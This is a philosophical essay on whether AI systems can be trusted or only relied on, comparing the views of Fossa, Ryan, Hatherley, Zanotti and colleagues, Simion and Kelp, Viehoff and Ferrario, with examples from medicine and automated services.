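Trust can pass along a chain, which is part of how artificial agents carry it between people. The client trusts her accountants, the accountants trust the vendor, and the vendor trusts the model company. Each party needs to know only the next one, provided it chooses carefully. If the accounting firm bought the first AI assistant it saw advertised, it let its client down even before any file was lost.

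Some people, however, turn to machines because they distrust other people. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites work by Molina and Sundar, who showed in 2024 that distrust of humans can, under some conditions, increase trust in AI. People who regard their institutions as corrupt or biased may imagine that machines are less so. The paper notes that researchers often assume instead that a public which trusts its institutions is more likely to trust AI.

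A man who welcomes an automated decision on his benefits because no official is involved hardly trusts the system's developers. Fossa can reply that the man misunderstands his situation, since people chose the data and the rules, and he depends on those people whether or not he thinks of them. He does depend on them, but depending on someone without realizing it is not trusting them. Mediated trust is therefore a better account of whom users could rightly hold responsible than of what they all feel.

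Caltagirone and colleagues account for the many people involved by attributing trustworthiness to a whole network, of which the AI system is one part. They take three categories from the philosopher Adriano Fabris: trust between persons, trustworthiness as an extension of that trust to artefacts by analogy, and reliability as procedural safety. When people say they trust an artefact, they trust the process that led to its results and the designers who organised that process. The designers in turn depend on developers, producers and regulators. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes a similar view, on which people trust assemblages of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. It adds that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system even if it formally complies with ethical principles.

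This is close to Fossa's view, since Caltagirone and colleagues also deny that machines deserve trust in themselves. But the network account can explain a kind of failure that he would find difficult. Suppose the vendor had never promised a confirmation step because it assumed that firms check their own recipients, and the firm did not check because it assumed that the assistant would. Neither broke its word to the other. The arrangement still did not deserve the client's trust, and looking for someone who betrayed her could miss what was wrong with it.

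However, a network cannot apologise or pay damages. Caltagirone and colleagues concede that their perspective does not automatically settle who is legally responsible for what an AI system does. They want regulators to define trustworthy AI across everyone who creates a system or produces the information it uses. In the case of the client's misdirected file, that could include dozens of parties, each able to blame another. She is better off with her accountants' existing promise, because they can answer to her first and then take the matter up with the vendor.

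## Whether the concept of trust can be extended to AI

Like Fossa, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger denies that people can trust AI in the full sense. He sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, but attacked their central phrase, "trustworthy AI", in a 2019 newspaper article. Zanotti and colleagues quote him as calling the idea "conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". Philosophers who want to keep the phrase have to explain what trusting an AI system would involve, if it differs from trusting a person.

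### Ryan, Hatherley and Starke

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* gives an argument for Metzinger's charge. Ryan lists five components of trust between people. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, is vulnerable if they don't, may feel betrayed if they don't, and thinks the other acts from a certain motive. "Affective" accounts take this motive to be goodwill, and "normative" accounts take it to be a commitment to doing what one ought. "Rational" accounts, Ryan's name for the epistemic ones, leave out both motive and betrayal.

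Ryan argues that AI can satisfy the first three components but feels nothing about being counted on and cannot bear responsibility. Only the rational account therefore fits AI, and he thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. Trust often goes beyond what past behavior supports, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty despite a history of broken promises. He quotes Fossa's 2019 paper to distinguish betrayal from disappointment, which "refers to functional expectations that are not met".

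Ryan limited his argument to systems built for specific tasks, because more general AI was still speculative in 2020. Companies now sell models that handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Their versatility alone doesn't refute him, since a system can handle many tasks without feeling anything or being responsible for what it does.

Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion about medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. He compares Stan, a burglar who counts on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, with Brendan, who is in chronic pain and counts on the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. An AI system has no motives, and it cannot take on a doctor's obligation toward a patient who trusts her. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will look for someone to blame among the designers, the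 supervising doctor and the hospital.

Hatherley also worries that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust. In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), he rejects the physician Eric Topol's hope that AI will restore trust between patients and doctors by giving them more time together.

Fossa's idea of mediated trust suggests a less bleak description. Brendan could trust his doctor to know when to defer, and trust the makers to have tested the system properly. Hatherley does not consider this, because he sets aside trust in groups and institutions. But Brendan has never met the makers, so he may still lose something if their judgement replaces his doctor's.

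Georg Starke and his co-authors defended trust in medical AI in 2022. Zanotti and colleagues report that Starke's group accepts that only something with intentions can be trustworthy, but weakens the notion of intention so that AI systems may qualify. Hatherley's 2020 paper quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were programmed to discover and serve his interests. Since such a machine would have intentions in a weak sense, Hardin's remark gives a reason to resist the argument of Starke's group.

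People say that they trust machines, which seems to favour Starke. Hatherley, however, takes such statements to mean only that the machine is reliable.

### Whether Fossa's argument depends on goodwill

Zanotti and colleagues intend their syllogism about motives, goodwill and obligations to cover Ryan, Hatherley and Fossa. It fits Ryan and Hatherley closely but Fossa less well, because something can have goodwill without being free to choose its own ends.

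Ryan gives the example of a dog that tears up the couch when left alone at home, and he says that its owner can at most be disappointed, not betrayed. A lack of affection can't explain this, because the dog may well be fond of its owner. A better explanation is that the dog cannot weigh the owner's claim on it or answer for ignoring that claim. The ability to do these things is close to what Fossa means by freedom.

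Ryan also discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's imagined robot chauffeur, which will not run a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to say that the robot betrayed him. This judgment, too, is based on freedom rather than goodwill, since the robot's software left it unable to act otherwise.

The syllogism reaches Fossa's conclusion for a different reason. Someone could connect the two reasons by adding that only a being free to choose its ends can have obligations. Without that addition, showing that trust doesn't require goodwill would count against Baier's account but not against Fossa's argument.

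### Two notions with a shared core

Zanotti and colleagues agree that current AI systems lack motives and obligations. They propose that trust in AI and trust between people are distinct notions with a common core. In both cases, the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust also has an ethical side, which gives some guarantee to a person who is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

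They illustrate the guarantee with a colleague, Jessie, who holds a rickety ladder while someone climbs it. The climber can't be certain that Jessie won't let go, but Jessie has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, the guarantee is supposed to come from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

Zanotti and colleagues want this second notion because it is useful. A system for detecting skin cancer may match or outperform doctors in tests but do significantly worse on dark skin because its developers trained it on too few images of it. The system may also be so opaque that nobody can work out why it classified a mole as cancerous. They think that "trustworthy" can capture these problems and that "reliable" does not.

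They reply to Fossa that the charge of a category mistake assumes that trust in AI must follow the model of trust in people, and they see no need for this assumption. They also deny that their approach would license a special kind of trust for elevators and thermostats. Unlike these devices, AI systems make weighty decisions with a high degree of autonomy, often in opaque ways, so their behaviour is uncertain much as a person's is. Fossa gave them extensive feedback on the manuscript, though this doesn't mean he agreed.

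The proposal answers Fossa's question about what trust adds to reliance. But Jessie can recognise an obligation and keep it, while a skin cancer detector has no commitment to being fair. If the detector is fair, it is because people collected suitable images and checked the results for different groups of patients. Once they stop checking, its fairness is no longer guaranteed, and a patient harmed by its bias has a complaint against them. Fossa can therefore want every feature that Zanotti and colleagues want and still say that people provide the guarantee.

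### Obligations that come from a function

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree with Fossa more deeply. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that a thing can have obligations because of its function. A diagnostic system is supposed to diagnose correctly, so it fails to meet an obligation when it misdiagnoses, whether or not it has feelings or chose that purpose. Simion and Kelp therefore base an artificial agent's obligations on the purpose its designers gave it, which Fossa thinks counts against trusting it.

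A clock ought to keep time, in the ordinary sense that we judge clocks by whether they do. But a slow clock wrongs nobody, and its owner cannot demand that it justify itself. The moral expectations Fossa describes include a right to hold someone to account, and having a function does not seem enough to create that right. He could therefore regard trustworthiness in Simion and Kelp's sense as a form of reliability.

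A function may also conflict with the user's interests. Amina's car ranked trips by fare, and it did what its makers built it to do when it left her daughter at the school gate. Simion and Kelp could say that the car was trustworthy for earning fares but not for collecting children. That seems right, but Amina then depends on the company's honesty to find out whose purposes the car serves.

### Choosing a concept of trust

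Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as a problem of "conceptual engineering". He asks which concept of trust it would be best to have, not only what "trust" means now. He requires a good concept to distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, account for people's feelings when trust fails, and make sense of distrust.

He then compares accounts that limit trust to full agents with accounts that don't. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, for example, thinks people trust whatever they rely on without questioning it, including a rope or the ground. This view separates trust from reliance, since the hiker with misgivings about the old bridge relies on it without trusting it. However, the view also implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

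Viehoff doubts that betrayal marks the boundary between trust and reliance as neatly as most philosophers suppose. A lecturer whose student misses an online meeting feels slightly annoyed, not betrayed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than disappointment. He suggests that all failures of trust share the sudden reversal of an expectation. But only the student owes an apology, and this is the difference that Fossa cares about. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) points to gratitude as a positive response to fulfilled trust, and notes that speaking of reliance on AI avoids such awkward implications.

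Viehoff finds neither option clearly better as long as people know which concept they are using. In practice they may not know, and might call an AI system trustworthy in a thin sense but then expect from it what they expect from a trustworthy person. He takes this risk seriously but thinks critics have overlooked a drawback of ruling out trust in AI. If nobody can trust AI, nobody can distrust it either, and a wary user can only decline to rely on it. Distrust allows for suspicion and anger, which may be useful when large companies more or less force people to use systems they don't understand. Expressing distrust publicly may also push designers to meet higher standards.

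On Fossa's view, Amina can distrust the company. That is usually better than distrusting the car, because the company, unlike the car, can change the rule about fares. But someone who doesn't know who made a system can't direct her distrust at its maker, and saying "I don't trust this thing" may be her only way to voice her suspicion.

Viehoff sees some reason to favour a moderate account by Philip Nickel. Nickel holds that people trust a medical AI system when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its proper purpose, but that they blame its designer if it fails. This is very close to Fossa's mediated trust. Fossa says that people trust the designer rather than the system, but on his account too, they blame the designer for failures.

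### Trust as a degree of reliance

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, *Minds and Machines*, December 2025) gives up the search for something that turns reliance into trust. It starts from people's expectation that their reliance on AI be appropriate, efficient and calibrated.

Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to judge whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when the system is wrong. His reliance is efficient if he doesn't waste time and effort on checking. It is calibrated if it is based on the system's actual characteristics, including its accuracy, safety and transparency.

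Ferrario links trust to how efficiently a person relies on a system. Bob consults the documentation and asks colleagues for second opinions before accepting a prediction, and an engineer has built him a custom interface. His colleagues use the same system equally well with far less effort, so they trust it more. Ferrario adopts Taddeo's idea that trust is a property of a relation, and holds that every case of reliance involves some degree of trust. Other things being equal, trust rises as monitoring falls. It also rises with the expected gain, which depends on the user's confidence in the system. This gives researchers something to measure in a field where systematic reviews have found no consistent body of evidence.

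Ferrario replies to philosophers like Fossa that the formula "reliance plus an extra factor" comes from relations between people, and that anyone who applies it to AI must justify doing so. Fossa could justify it by pointing out that people now delegate to AI tasks they used to delegate to one another, and that the word "trust" carries over expectations from delegating to people.

Ferrario also intends the approach to cover trust between people, where it gives an odd result. It implies that if Hatherley's burglar becomes so sure of the homeowner's habits that he stops watching her house, he trusts her more. With AI, Ferrario concedes that trust may matter less, and reliance more, than many had thought. He and Fossa therefore mostly agree about how users relate to AI systems, although Ferrario calls confident, unmonitored reliance a high level of trust.

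### Fossa on borrowed words

In his later paper, Fossa explains why such disputes keep arising. He calls the habit of extending words for living things to machines "the game of semantic extension". People use these words because artificial agents are designed to resemble living things. They have also done so for a long time, since stories about artificial beings go back at least to the *Iliad*. And nobody could have thought of a self-driving car without thinking of human drivers. Fossa concludes that people cannot avoid extending words in this way, because technical terms are too cumbersome to replace ordinary ones and even their inventors need ordinary language to explain them.

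Fossa also thinks that calling an artificial agent a mere tool leaves something out. Unlike a hammer or a dishwasher, a self-driving car works without supervision and adapts to its surroundings. He therefore wants to describe artificial agents as similar to both tools and organisms in some ways and different from them in others. This partly answers Donati, who complained that those who say we can only rely on AI, not trust it, treat it like a shelf.

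One risk of borrowed words, as already described, is that users expect too much of machines. Fossa adds that applying a word to machines can change how people apply it to humans. They may start to describe human activities by technological criteria, which are easier to measure, and then mistake these for the word's true meaning. For example, parents who get used to "trustworthy" meaning a low error rate might choose a babysitter by her record of punctuality and forget to ask whether she has good judgement. Ferrario's account makes this risk more concrete because it uses the same quantities to measure trust between people and trust in machines.

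Fossa advises paying attention to differences. Someone who applies a borrowed word to a machine should make clear which features the word highlights and which it hides, what purpose it serves, and how the new use might affect the old one. He warns against using such words naively, but also against restricting their use too strictly, because that leads to jargon and confusion.

Fossa does not withdraw his 2019 thesis in the later paper. He cites the earlier article as an attempt at this kind of argument about word choice, and he still lists trustworthiness, along with love and care, among the qualities that artificial agents lack. But he also wants to find the specific sense in which they may legitimately be called "intelligent, creative, autonomous, and so on". If "intelligent" can have such a sense, it is hard to see why "trustworthy" could not, as long as speakers explain how it differs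 from the human sense, as Zanotti and colleagues try to do. So Fossa's view of the relation itself stays the same, but his objection to the word becomes weaker, since a careful speaker might be able to use it without misleading people.

### What turns on the word

Ryan and Fossa both fear that talk of trust will make people treat machines as human. The evidence is mixed. Viehoff cites Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people who think trust applies to AI are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. This suggests that many users already use the word in a less demanding sense. He also cites experiments in which young adults were more likely than older people to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seems autonomous. Growing up with such systems may therefore do more than the word "trust" to make people treat machines as human.

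Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy helps companies avoid responsibility. He argues that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash by saying that the car had made its own decision. He wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", which he thinks keeps the burden on those who develop and use the technology.

Zanotti and colleagues consider the suggestion that "reliance" could be broadened to include ethical standards. They fear this would also take responsibility away from people by turning ethics into a matter of technical design. Both worries are reasonable, but using the word "trust" or "reliance" doesn't determine who is responsible. A company that advertises reliable AI can still blame its customers when something goes wrong.

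"Reliable" can cover more of fairness than Zanotti and colleagues suggest. A skin cancer detector that often fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and we can see this by asking for whom it is reliable. Other kinds of unfairness are harder to describe as unreliability. An insurer might use accurate predictions of illness to charge sick people more, and many would call that unfair even if every prediction came true. Transparency is also distinct from reliability, since a system can be right every time without anyone being able to explain its answers.

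But this doesn't make the word "trustworthy" necessary. A regulator can require an AI system to be reliable, fair and transparent, and spell out what each involves. Fossa could accept all three words and keep "trustworthy" for the people who have to meet the requirements.
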